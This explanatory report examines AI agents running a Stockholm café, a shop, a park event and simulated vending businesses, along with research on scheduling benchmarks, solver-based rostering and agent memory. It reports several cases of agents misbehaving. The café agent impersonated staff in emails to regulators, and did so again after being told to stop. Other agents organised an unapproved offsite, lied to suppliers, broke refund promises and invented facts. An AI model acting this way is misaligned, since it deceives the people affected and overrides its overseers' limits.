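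In the most serious episode, Mona impersonated an Andon Labs employee to get a licence to sell alcohol, and did so again after someone told it to stop, Fresh Cup reports. PYMNTS reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Mona may have lost the instruction between one run and the next, as Luna lost its handbook, or it may have had the instruction and ignored it. Better records would help with the first problem, but the second requires a block on the action itself.

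### A new model in the same café

By June, Andon Labs had moved Mona from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two models ran the place. Grzelczak noticed the change. The earlier Mona considered ideas, replied in its own time and didn't push. The newer one checked the stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some. It still listened to him on small matters. When he asked for a sandwich fridge, it bought a cheaper cold plate instead, and it agreed to stop having sandwiches made in advance after he explained that they spoiled before they sold.

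The closer supervision did not keep the café stocked. On the day the columnist visited, Mona had ordered no cinnamon buns and most of the menu was unavailable. One bad day is weak evidence about a model, and it isn't clear which of the two models was running when Mona forgot to mention the 150 guests. But Mona asked why nobody had bought the buns and then failed to order any, so it was still making the same mistake as in April, even though its tone had changed.

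In Stockholm, the baristas provide most of the human help when Mona, the AI agent, needs it. A woman from Andon Labs lives nearby and looks after the till and the technical side, but she rarely comes in because the aim is for Mona to manage without her. During the June visit, the handset that customers use to talk to Mona wasn't working, so Grzelczak asked Mona the columnist's questions and read out the answers.

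By then the café had 18,486 kronor left of the 300,000 it had started with in March. The loss is less serious than it looks because much of the money went on one-time set-up costs. The $13,000 deposit accounts for more than two-fifths of the total, if it came out of the same budget and is refundable. The lack of customers is a bigger worry. AFP reported 50 to 80 a day in April. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that by November the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded its takings. A critic on Hacker News had argued in the spring that the early sales came from people in Stockholm's technology scene who wanted to see a gimmick. The later figures fit that explanation, though a lack of sandwiches may also have kept customers from becoming regulars.

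### A party for a hundred people

Agents can't retry an event the next morning, as they can when a café runs out of bread, and guests are free not to come. In spring 2025, agents in the AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, tried to organise one. Each agent in the village has a computer with internet access and shares a group chat that visitors can join. At the time, the agents ran for two hours a day. Four of them chose the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, published on Sage's website, reports that 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco on 18 June 2025. AI Digest's daily log, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, gives about 25, but a Claude model summarised it and AI Digest warns of possible errors. The effort took 33 days and about 48 hours of running time.

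The agents divided the work in the first few hours. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the story, Claude Sonnet 3.7 turned it into slides and later handled the sign-up form and publicity, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made pictures, and OpenAI's o3 looked for a venue. After three days, Sage replaced GPT-4.1 with another OpenAI model, o4-mini, and three days later it replaced o4-mini with Claude Opus 4. Responsibilities were clear enough, but the agents were bad at passing finished work to each other. Gemini never shared its best pictures. It managed to email one image to all the others, but they ignored it, and the slides used cruder art.

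The search for a venue took up most of the month. The agent in charge, o3, began by inventing a budget. Over 26 days it sent one email to a venue, while Sonnet sent three and Opus four. A human organiser could send that many in a morning. Sonnet was already negotiating with one venue when it learned that the place cost $7,500, more than the invented budget allowed. The agents found a free room at the Oakland library, but it closed at 5:30 p.m. and they had planned the event for 7 p.m. On the first day, o3 had also found a 280-seat public hall that required an application 30 days ahead. The party took place just over a month later, so the agents would have had to apply almost at once to get the hall for that date.

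When the library didn't answer the agents' emails, Opus concluded that somebody would have to phone. Opus recognised that none of the agents could speak on the phone, and Sonnet asked the staff to make the call, but o3 assured the others that it was taking care of the calls. A visitor to the chat then pointed out that the library took bookings online. About a week before the event, a staff member named Adam told the agents to stop looking for venues, pick a public park, skip the permit and concentrate on getting people to come. They chose Dolores Park.

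Another of o3's inventions did more damage and spread through the agents' memory stores. o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file with that name, and created an empty one. All four agents then searched for the lost contents for four days, although several people told them there had never been any. o3 even reported digital fingerprints for files that didn't exist. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox, but the result contained only the addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk. Adam eventually explained that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory."

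A person who misremembers a list usually gives up when colleagues say they have never seen it. Here the other agents had written the claim down as a fact, so each agent that checked with another got a confirmation. The agents spent days looking for 93 guests they had made up, without checking the sign-up form. Two days before the party they believed that nobody had confirmed, until Opus opened the form and found eight real replies.

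People couldn't get to the form for part of that time. The agents made several versions that the public couldn't open, and o3 posted web addresses with the ends missing because it typed them from memory. Visitors to the chat taught the agents to copy and paste. One person reported that the form was broken, and Sonnet repaired it.

The agents also needed someone to run the event in the park. Opus emailed two people who had signed up, and both agreed. Meanwhile, Sonnet had asked on Twitter, and a third person, Larissa Schiavo, volunteered and got the job. Because the two agents hadn't coordinated, they had three volunteers for one role. This is a minor problem at a party, but a café that filled a shift this way would have to send two people home.

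That evening, Schiavo read out the slides and the audience voted on how the story should continue. One slide was missing some of its text, and Opus rewrote it while people waited. This was among the agents' best moments, and it came when a human in front of an audience was telling the agents immediately what was wrong. The group then wanted pizza, and Opus tried to order some. A few minutes later, strangers from a running group brought over their leftover cheese pizzas. An attendee had to tell Opus, "You didn't order anything". Otherwise, Opus could easily have recorded a successful delivery.

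Sage's staff and visitors therefore did much of the repair work. They ended the venue search, corrected the false memory, provided the livestream, fixed the links and hosted the party. Some visitors also took up hours by asking for emails about budgies or posting texts about liberating AIs. Willison recalls that the village's agents later infuriated someone outside the project, the programmer Rob Pike, by sending him an unsolicited thank-you email.

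The models of spring 2025 were much less capable than current ones and had little experience or help to draw on. A newer model might not type a web address from memory. But the sign-ups nobody checked in 2025 and the 150 guests nobody mentioned in 2026 are similar failures, because in both cases the agents already had the information or could have found it in one step.

### Companies with one human, and a vending machine

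In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded the start-up HurumoAI. He told Scientific American that all of its other founders and employees were AI agents he had created. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes it as an experiment to evaluate what such agents can and can't do. Futurism reports that while Ratliff was away, the agents raced to organise a team gathering away from the office without his permission.

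Luna mostly left things undone, while the HurumoAI agents did something nobody had approved. The two failures may have a related cause. An agent acts when something triggers it, and in a company made up almost entirely of agents, one agent's message can trigger the next, so a plan can keep growing without anyone asking whether it is wanted. The questions for Ratliff's episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking included why autonomous agents need triggers and stop conditions, which are rules for when to begin and when a task is finished. In a smaller example from the AI Village, Gemini sent more than 40 messages in a row announcing that it would now stop using its computer, and Adam had to step in to make it stop.

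The podcast also raised the question of what false selves an agent can create when its memory is a growing log. In Project Vend, Claudius, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, had already claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. It also invented people and meetings, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop*. Mona's invitations to in-person interviews are a milder version of the same error, but they are harder to spot because an applicant has no reason to doubt an ordinary invitation.

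Invented meetings are also especially harmful in coordination, because the agent then acts as if someone had agreed to something. When an agent breaks a promise, the other person is left relying on something that won't happen. Daily Sabah reports that an agent in a vending machine simulation promised customers refunds and never paid them. It also lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get a better deal, which the Associated Press calls intentional. It is less clear whether the agent forgot the refunds or never meant to pay them, since customers lose the same money either way.

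In a later trial of Claude at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, the agent gave away nearly all of its stock within a few days, according to Fresh Cup. Luna approved every request for leave, which hurt its shop in a similar way.

### Which failures recur

Andon Labs set up the shop, the café and the vending machine, so failures shared by all three could partly come from the way it builds its agents. Failures that also appeared in the AI Village or HurumoAI are stronger evidence of a general problem, because other people built those. Some failures appear only once because the other agents had little opportunity to repeat them. The village's agents, for instance, ran for only two hours a day and had no employees, so they could not have woken anyone on staff at midnight.

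| Failure | Andon Market | Andon Café | AI Village party | HurumoAI and vending trials | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten commitment or rule | Lateness policy | Holiday requests | Pictures never shared | Refunds never paid (simulation) | Recurs |
| Missed deadline | Overdue written warning | Bread and wholesale orders | None reported | None reported | Recurs, at Andon Labs only |
| Invented fact | Payment offered from an account it lacked | Interviews in person | Budget and 93-person list | People and meetings | Recurs |
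| Badly timed message | None reported | Slack messages at night | None reported | None reported | One case |
| Failure to act unprompted | Lateness without consequences | Staff not told of 150 guests | Sign-ups left unchecked | None reported | Recurs |
| Unwanted or endless action | Repeat orders of unsold stock | Ten orders in 48 hours | 40 messages about stopping | Unapproved offsite | Recurs |
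| Staff asked to pay for supplies | None reported | Personal credit cards | None reported | None reported | One case |
| Impersonating a real colleague | None reported | Emails about a licence | None reported | None reported | One case |

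## Is working out the schedule the hard part?

Luna scheduled nobody at Andon Market for three days, although a roster for a shop with two or three employees is easy to calculate. A solver, a program that searches for the best solution under a set of rules, can do it almost instantly, and recent language models can write the input for one. The calculation can be hard in larger workplaces, because each extra choice about whether someone works a given shift doubles the number of possible rosters, and a hospital ward has hundreds of such choices. But language models have more trouble finding out what the rules are, and calculation can't help when no roster satisfies the rules.

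### The roster as a set of constraints

Suppose a shop opens seven days a week and needs one person each day. Ana and Ben can each work five days. Ana cannot work on Sunday, and Ben cannot work on Monday or Tuesday. For each person p and day d, let the variable x(p, d) equal 1 if that person works that day and 0 if not. Two people and seven days make 14 variables, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to fill in the week. The shop's requirements then become three kinds of constraint:

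- Minimum coverage: x(Ana, d) + x(Ben, d) ≥ 1 for every day d.
- Maximum hours, counted here in days: x(p, Mon) + x(p, Tue) + … + x(p, Sun) ≤ 5 for each person p.
- Availability: x(Ana, Sun) = 0, x(Ben, Mon) = 0 and x(Ben, Tue) = 0.

A solver begins with what the constraints force. Ana can't work on Sunday, so Ben must. Ben can't work on Monday or Tuesday, so Ana must. Wednesday to Saturday remain open. Ana has three working days left and Ben has four. There are 16 ways to give each open day to one person, and only one of them breaks a rule, by putting Ana on all four and making her week six days long. That leaves 15 rosters with one person a day. This one divides the week almost evenly:

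| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In larger problems the forced moves soon run out. The solver then tries a value, such as Ana working on Wednesday, follows the consequences, and goes back if it reaches a contradiction. To find the best roster, it also needs a quantity to minimise, such as the wage bill or the number of refused requests. For each group of rosters that share the choices made so far, it calculates a lower limit on that quantity, often by temporarily allowing fractions such as half a shift. If the limit is higher than the value for a complete roster it has found, it discards the whole group without checking each roster in it. When no groups remain, it has proved that its best roster is optimal.

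### Ben asks for Sunday off

Now Ben asks for Sunday off, which adds the constraint x(Ben, Sun) = 0. Coverage on Sunday requires x(Ana, Sun) + x(Ben, Sun) ≥ 1, but both variables are now 0, so no roster satisfies every constraint. A manager who only added up the available days would miss this, because Ana can still work five days and Ben four, for a total of nine, and the shop needs only seven. A solver reports that the problem is infeasible, and many solvers can also list a minimal set of conflicting constraints. Here, those constraints are that the shop opens on Sunday, Ana can't work then, and Ben can't either.

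Someone has to change one of those facts. The manager can ask Ana and Ben, and may learn that Ana would work one Sunday in exchange for a Friday off, or that Ben only needs the morning off. The manager can also hire a third person, which adds seven variables, or close the shop on Sunday, which removes a coverage constraint. The solver can recalculate after any of these changes, but it has no information about what Ana would say. The options also depend on how much notice Ben gives. If he asks a month ahead, the shop has time to hire, but if he asks on Saturday evening, the manager can only ask around or close.

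It also matters whether Ben is stating a requirement or a wish. Planners call a requirement a hard constraint and a wish a soft constraint, which the roster may break at a price. Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, use a set of nurse rosters in which the solver minimises

V₁ + 2V₂ + 3V₃ + 100U + O.

V₁, V₂ and V₃ count the refused requests that nurses felt slightly, moderately or strongly about. U counts the required positions that nobody fills, and O counts the surplus staff. With these weights, if Ben strongly prefers to have Sunday off, refusing him adds 3 to the penalty and an empty shop adds 100, so the best roster has Ben at work. If his day off is a hard constraint, the best roster has nobody on Sunday and a penalty of 100. The solver still finishes normally and reports no infeasibility, because the formula penalizes an empty shift but allows it, so someone has to check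 the penalty to see that the shop will be shut.

The two rosters differ only because of something Ben knows and the manager has to ask about. Luna approved every leave request, in effect treating each one as a hard constraint and coverage as expendable.

### From finding a meeting time to rostering a ward

Researchers first tested language models on easier scheduling than this. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) gave models three planning tasks written in ordinary language, with all the necessary information in the prompt. One was calendar scheduling, which meant finding a time for a 30- or 60-minute meeting among up to seven people (*Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, 2024). Another was planning a trip through several cities. GPT-4 solved 31.1% of the trips and Gemini 1.5 Pro 34.8%, but every model scored below 5% on trips with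 ten cities.

Newer models have nearly solved the calendar task. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-5.4 solved 82.9% of the calendar problems and Gemini 3 Flash solved 93.0%, both without help from other software. They regard the benchmark as saturated and its tasks as closer to satisfying constraints than to planning a long series of actions. However, Gemini 3 Flash solved 98.4% of the trip-planning problems, while GPT-5.4 solved only 5.3%. Grading may explain part of the gap, because another language model compared the answers with the correct ones, and La Malfa and colleagues warn that such judges can be unreliable.

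Staff rosters are a harder test because they have many more rules. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, gave 13 models 149 nurse rosters along with other scheduling problems, and told them to write out the finished schedule without tools, code or explanation. Eighty of the rosters covered 25 staff for a week, and 69 covered between 10 and 50 staff for four weeks. A program then checked whether each answer obeyed every hard constraint. These are the shares of valid rosters for five of the models:

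| Model | One week, plain wording | One week, reworded and reordered | Four weeks, easiest | Four weeks, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 91% | 97% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 85% | 88% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 17.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

All 13 models averaged about 2% on the hardest four-week rosters. Many models did better on the easiest four-week rosters than on the one-week ones, probably because most of the four-week rules are preferences, and breaking a preference lowers a roster's score without making it invalid.

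The jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, two models dated seven weeks apart, looks too large to come from ability alone. Sharma and Sharma ran every model on its default settings, so one model may have reasoned for a long time before answering and another hardly at all. They note that more reasoning might improve the results.

They also found that the order of the rules mattered. When the constraints were shuffled, with names and numbers unchanged, the rate at which five of the models broke them changed by more than chance would explain. GPT-5.4 was one of the five, but GPT-5.5 was steady. This matters in a real workplace, where rules arrive piecemeal. The manager may learn about maximum hours from a contract in March and about Ben's Tuesdays from a text message in June.

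The Next Web named Claude Sonnet 4.6 as Luna's model. Its 17.5% result would be alarming in a hospital, but it is weak evidence about Andon Market, where the schedule is much smaller. A week for 25 nurses and four kinds of shift takes 700 yes-or-no variables, while a week for three shop workers with one shift a day takes 21. A model that writes out a roster that small can easily check each day. The size of the calculation is therefore an unlikely cause of whatever went wrong in the shop.

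### Writing the program instead of the roster

A model that can't reliably produce a large roster itself can still use a solver. The model translates the rules into code, the solver searches for a schedule, and the model reads the result. In *StaffPro* (2025), an early design of this kind, the agent leaves the constraints to a separate scheduler because simply prompting a model for a schedule "would hardly produce good results".

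Goel and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash, with extra room to reason, 15 published nurse-rostering problems written out in words. When the model had to write the roster itself, it failed on 13 of the 15. Ten of those attempts produced no roster that could be scored, and three broke hard constraints, such as limits on working time or consecutive days. The two valid rosters had penalties 407 and 897 points above the best possible, on a scale where refusing one mild request adds one point. When the same model wrote code for a solver, all 15 rosters were valid. Nine were optimal, and the other six were within two points of optimal.

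Those last few points seem to come mostly from guessing how much each nurse cared about a shift. The problems used the phrases "slightly prefers" and "strongly prefers", and the model had to choose its own numbers for them. When Goel and colleagues supplied the original numbers, the solver code reached the optimum on 14 of the 15 problems and failed on the other.

Even the near-perfect rosters left about 5% of the required positions empty on average. Each empty position adds a 100-point penalty, so the solver would have filled any that a nurse could legally have taken. Some of these wards didn't have enough people, the same problem as Ben's Sunday on a larger scale. Better software can't fill those positions, so a manager would have to ask someone to do more, bring in outside staff or run the ward short.

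Models can also make mistakes when writing the program. In a smaller trial, Sharma and Sharma asked nine of their models for solver code. GPT-5.4 went from solving 8.5% of all the scheduling problems to 39.6%, and it solved all one hundred problems about assigning factory jobs to machines, after solving none of them without code. But it still solved none of the one-week nurse rosters, and the best of the nine models solved only about 10%. A solver applies a mistranslated rule exactly as written, so one misreading can spoil every roster of the same type. Gemini 3.8 Flash's later success shows that newer models can translate the rules correctly, at least when the problem statement contains all of them.

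The most common mistake is leaving out a rule. Goel and colleagues also tested 435 conventional problems with only hard constraints. The solver code gave 47 answers better than the true optimum, which is possible only if a constraint is missing or too loose, and 22 that were worse. A missing rule is hard to notice because it makes the result look good. If the model leaves out the rule that Ben can't work on Tuesday, the solver has more rosters to choose from and may well find one that shares the week more fairly. Nobody then learns of the error until Tuesday morning. Luna's approval of a month without a day off was the same kind of omission.

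### Preferences that nobody has written down

All of these tests supply the rules, but in most workplaces somebody has to collect them first. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (2025), which describes a solver for a Japanese hospital with about 760 nurses, notes that head nurses hold both explicit and implicit knowledge about the roster. Standard models of nurse scheduling have three shifts (day, evening and night). The hospital's model has eight. It also includes groups of nurses, groups of shifts, and dates from the previous month, which matter because a night shift on the 31st affects who can work on the 1st. Head nurses could state some of this if asked. They may notice other parts only when a draft roster looks wrong, for instance because it leaves two inexperienced nurses alone together.

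The scheduling task in *EconEvals* (2025) tests whether a model can match workers to tasks without knowing what either side prefers. After each failed proposal, the model learns of at least one "blocking pair", a worker and a task that would both do better with each other than with their proposed matches. Models that failed to use this feedback, and kept proposing matches with blocking pairs they already knew about, scored lower, particularly on the hardest version. Real staff give less helpful feedback, since a worker who dislikes a roster may only complain to a colleague.

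*PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extended the task over a simulated year in which ten invented employees received invitations to clashing meetings. Each employee had fixed priorities that were hidden from the model, such as putting deadlines before routine meetings. The model had to choose one of five clashing meetings and was then told whether it was right, 104 times in all. GPT-5 chose wrongly in 35% of its decisions. Random choice would be wrong 80% of the time, so the model could clearly judge to some extent which meetings matter. But it barely learned the particular person's priorities, and its error rate in the last quarter of the year was only about 9% lower, in relative terms, than in the first.

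Li and colleagues found no steady improvement when they increased the number of past decisions a small model, Qwen3-8B, could see from one to 20. Training a model to keep a short list of inferred priorities and revise it after each decision cut the average error rate by 55% compared with the best alternative. Models can therefore learn the task, but the general-purpose models of 2025 did not learn it just by reading past decisions. A shop manager has to make the same kind of inference about Ana, who has never said that she hates closing but has swapped out of it four times.

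Roster benchmarks have also begun to change the requests and rules partway through. *MAPLE* (2026) has an agent make a week's roster for 34 nurses and then revise it as requests arrive. Nurse N007 asks for the second day off, then N012 asks for the fourth. The next request, for the fifth day off, identifies the nurse only as the one who made the first request, so the agent has to recall who that was. Later updates replace the coverage table, the absences and the penalties. A solver can handle each version separately, but only if the agent gives it the current rules and the right nurse.

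In other tests, several people each hold some of the missing facts. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents a private calendar each and had them arrange five meetings by exchanging messages. A solver with access to all the calendars could always place every meeting. Across seven different models, the agents placed between 77% and 93% of them. The calendars had only 16 slots, so the search was small. The agents failed to place some meetings because the necessary facts were spread among them and everyone had to enter the same slot in their own calendar.

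### Scheduling by email, with people behind it

Software was arranging meetings by email before language models were. *Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017) describes a Microsoft system of the same name after a year of use and thousands of meetings. People emailed it to hand over a meeting, as they would with a personal assistant, and it contacted the others and found a time. Its workflows broke each common type of request into microtasks, small steps with a defined result. Software did a microtask when it could, and a human worker did it otherwise. If a request fitted none of the workflows, a trained human assistant handled the whole thing.

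Calendar.help needed people for two reasons. Some steps were too hard for the software of 2017, presumably including interpreting replies such as "Tuesday's fine unless the Oslo call moves", and some requests were so unusual that no designer had made a workflow for them. Current language models can probably interpret the Oslo email as well as most human workers. But reading better doesn't settle how to handle an unusual request, such as when the only possible hour is during someone's lunch with a client. Calendar.help had a defined process for sending such cases to a trained person. Luna and Mona also had people they could ask, but largely had to recognise for themselves when to do so.

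### Amazon's warehouse staffing software

Amazon has been testing software that recommends moving warehouse staff who are already in the building from one station to another. It isn't a language model acting as a manager, and it doesn't hire people, approve their leave or negotiate with them. The comparison is still useful because Amazon has far more data and engineering behind its calculation than any café, yet its managers often rejected the recommendations.

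Most of what is public about Amazon's staffing software comes from internal documents and Slack messages obtained by Business Insider. According to a summary in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), a tool named Full Facility Load Balancing rechecks staffing about every three minutes. As package volume shifts, it flags workers who could move from an overstaffed area to a busier one. A second system, DOPLERS, calculates staffing plans, according to *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The pilot concentrated on loading packages into outbound carts, and the documents set a goal of reaching every North American fulfilment centre with robots by the end of 2026.

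The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon calls these figures inaccurate and says they came from hypothetical models, not measured productivity. Such a projection also has to assume that managers follow the recommendations, and many did not.

Managers overrode the software, asked engineers to switch it off and found ways around it. IT之家 reports that some sites kept more staff than the plan allowed or hid hours by editing time records. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026), managers mainly complained that the software missed what was happening on the floor and overreacted to brief slowdowns. Fadilpasic (2026) reports in *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* that managers also said it could fail to recognise urgency and take workers away from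 areas that needed them. A check every three minutes makes overreaction easy. If a conveyor stops for five minutes, the workers beside it look idle at the next check, and if they are moved, they are missing when it restarts.

Some of the resistance was probably self-interested. Managers judged on their area's output have a reason to keep staff even when another area needs them more, and IT之家 reports that some managers did want to keep people to protect their own productivity. An outsider can't tell whether a manager is overriding the schedule to prevent a mistake or to hold on to workers.

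Amazon's planners concluded that recommendations alone would not change behaviour. They wanted the system to enforce its decisions, and one planning document listed enforcement as the final goal for 2026. Another argued that nobody could properly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. The argument has some merit, because when a manager rejects a recommendation, nobody finds out how it would have worked. But enforcing every recommendation would make the value of the managers' judgement just as hard to measure.

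The reports on Amazon contain no measured comparison, so it is unclear whether the overrides helped. Comparing the shifts that managers changed with the shifts they left alone wouldn't settle this either, since managers are more likely to step in on unusual days. A fairer test would enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts, allow overrides on the rest, and compare late packages and hours worked. *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) looks more broadly at how people and software share such decisions.

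Amazon told Business Insider that the story's premise was wrong. It said that it is piloting the tools at a small number of US sites, that managers remain responsible for staffing decisions, and that the quoted remarks come from an early planning document that doesn't reflect how the system works now. It also said the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. That claim is hard to reconcile with a plan for strict enforcement, though a plan written early in a pilot may never be carried out.

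### Assistants that leave the decision to the owner

Commercial products for small businesses are more cautious. On 12 November 2026 the payments company Square released Squaremates, an AI agent for restaurant owners that replaced a trial version named Managerbot. Fast Casual's *Square’s AI takes on menu, labor, marketing tasks for restaurant operators* (2026) reports that an owner can ask the agent to compare labour costs with sales over a period and propose a cheaper staffing schedule, but the owner makes the final decision.

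Under this arrangement, each side does the part it has the information for. Square already processes the restaurant's sales, so its agent can calculate that Monday evening sales don't cover two servers' wages, while the owner knows that one of those servers is training the other. But an owner busy enough to want the help may approve the schedule without reading it closely, and a quick look won't catch a missing rule. Schedules built to reduce labour costs also tend to remove slack, leaving fewer people to call when someone is ill.

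The same report describes a simpler use of Square's tools. Donnie McClanahan, who runs four cafés around Knoxville, Tennessee, had an AI coding agent build a board that combines the schedules and timecards from every location. He said he used to spend much of his morning "figuring out who's where and whether every location is covered". The board shows him who has turned up, so he can phone someone when a café has nobody, but it doesn't calculate a roster.

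## Why do agents lose track over weeks?

An AI agent that manages staff has to bring the right facts into its context window at the right moment, week after week. It can fail to record a fact, fail to look it up later, fail to apply it once it is in context, or fail to act when something is due because nothing prompts it. To a worker, all four failures look like forgetting, but the agent's records would show which one happened.

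| Cause | What the records would show | A case that may fit |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | An old message contains the fact, but the roster and memory store don't | Holiday requests that Mona did not remember |
| Recorded, not looked up | The memory store contains the fact, but the context window didn't | Luna's attendance policy |
| Looked up, not applied | The context window contained the fact, and the agent acted against it | Mona, which advertised that it was an AI, inviting applicants to meet in person |
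| Nothing prompted the agent | No run took place in time, or every run dealt with something else | Bread orders that missed the bakery's cut-off |

The only clear case is the attendance policy, which Luna found when told to search. Without the logs, explanations for the other cases are guesses. Controlled experiments give a better idea of how often each cause occurs.

### How old text leaves the context window

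One explanation comes from Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, who said that once an earlier order is outside the context window, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past" (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

The simplest harness keeps the most recent text, up to a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It drops older text regardless of importance, so a dozen emails about a broken oven can push out an earlier leave request.

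Compaction is more selective, but the agent has to guess what to keep. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of coding agents, calls a summary a prediction of what the session will need later. Summaries also reword what they keep, which can make an open question look settled. "Ben asked about Friday" might become "Ben is off on Friday". *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that each summary starts from the previous one, so repeated compaction can only discard more. If the first summary leaves out Ben's leave, later ones can't restore it unless the agent goes back to the log.

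Summaries seem especially likely to lose the kind of instruction a staff manager depends on. In real sessions between programmers and coding agents, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. A shop's equivalents would be "don't text anyone after eight" and "ask Chloe before you move her shifts". The same study also tested saving the full text to a file before each compaction, but this did not consistently beat an ordinary summary, perhaps because an agent has little reason to open the file if nothing in the summary indicates what is missing.

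### What happened in the vending machine simulation

Research by Andon Labs' own founders seems to contradict Hanna Petersson's explanation. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine to see whether the models could do a simple job for a long time. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and instruct a second agent, which stood in for a physical worker, to stock the machine. Each action advanced the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and every morning the agent received a report of sales and new email.

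Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. It was given only the latest 30,000 tokens as context, but it could save notes in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a searchable database. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. The one person who tried the task, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run made no sales and ended with $476. On average, every model stopped selling before its runs ended.

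To find out whether long inputs were to blame, Backlund and Petersson compared the day sales stopped with the day the context window filled up:

| Model | Sales stopped (average day) | Window full (average day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
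| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson concluded that a growing input alone could not explain the breakdowns. In their abstract, they go further and suggest that these "do not stem from memory limits".

The data don't support that stronger claim. A full window stops growing, but it also starts to lose old text, which is what Hanna Petersson was describing. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their windows had filled, three of them within six days. The correlation is low because of a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and rises to about 0.81 without it. Even that would not prove that lost text caused the breakdowns, because both columns count simulated days, and a model that does little each day will tend to both fill its window and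 stop selling late.

A second experiment is better evidence against the context-window explanation. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. Agents with larger windows did worse, whereas the largest window should have helped most if lost text were the main problem. The experiment tested only one weak model, with five runs per setting, and results varied widely between runs.

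The transcripts suggest a different problem, in which agents mistook expected deliveries for completed ones and did not check again. The agent would read a supplier's email giving an expected delivery date, then assume on that morning that the goods had arrived. It would tell the second agent to restock, get an error, and treat the error as a crisis. Checking again in the afternoon would have solved the problem, but in its shortest run Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the delivery, and then sent the supplier increasingly extreme legal threats.

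Lost text could still explain why Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, if other messages had pushed the earlier orders out of its context. It can't be the whole explanation, because Mona could have searched its sent email before ordering again. Over several weeks, a shop produces more text than an agent can usefully keep in context, so the agent has to look things up.

### Notes that the agent never opens

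Sonnet wrote long daily summaries of sales and stock in its scratchpad but never retrieved them. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may have helped it reason, but the scratchpad was useless as a memory store.

*DyadMem* (2026) measures how much models lose at each stage of using a memory store. It tested 20 models, 16 of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. When the models received the right memories, they answered between 78.7% and 96.3% of questions correctly. When they had to record, update and find the memories themselves, the open-weight models averaged 47.7% and the four proprietary models 57.4%. Most of the loss therefore came before the model had to use the facts in an answer:

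- Recording: the open-weight models saved only 15.1% of the memories they should have saved.
- Updating: when a model deleted an entry, the deletion was wrong about four times in five.
- Finding: the leading models' first search result was correct for 85–89% of questions, but they found less than 63% of all the entries they needed.

The last figure matters for rosters because a staffing decision usually depends on several facts. To decide whether Dev can open on Tuesday, an agent needs to know whether Dev is free, has a key and has finished training. Finding one of the three could be worse than finding none, since it may give the agent enough confidence to stop looking.

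Search can also miss relevant notes. Memory systems commonly turn each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the notes whose numbers are closest to those of the query. This works when the query resembles the note, but in many of the 1,265 tasks in *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it doesn't. In one, a user mentions early in a conversation that a cello is in the trunk of a taxi, and much later says "I've arrived." A good assistant would mention the cello, but the two messages have no words in common.

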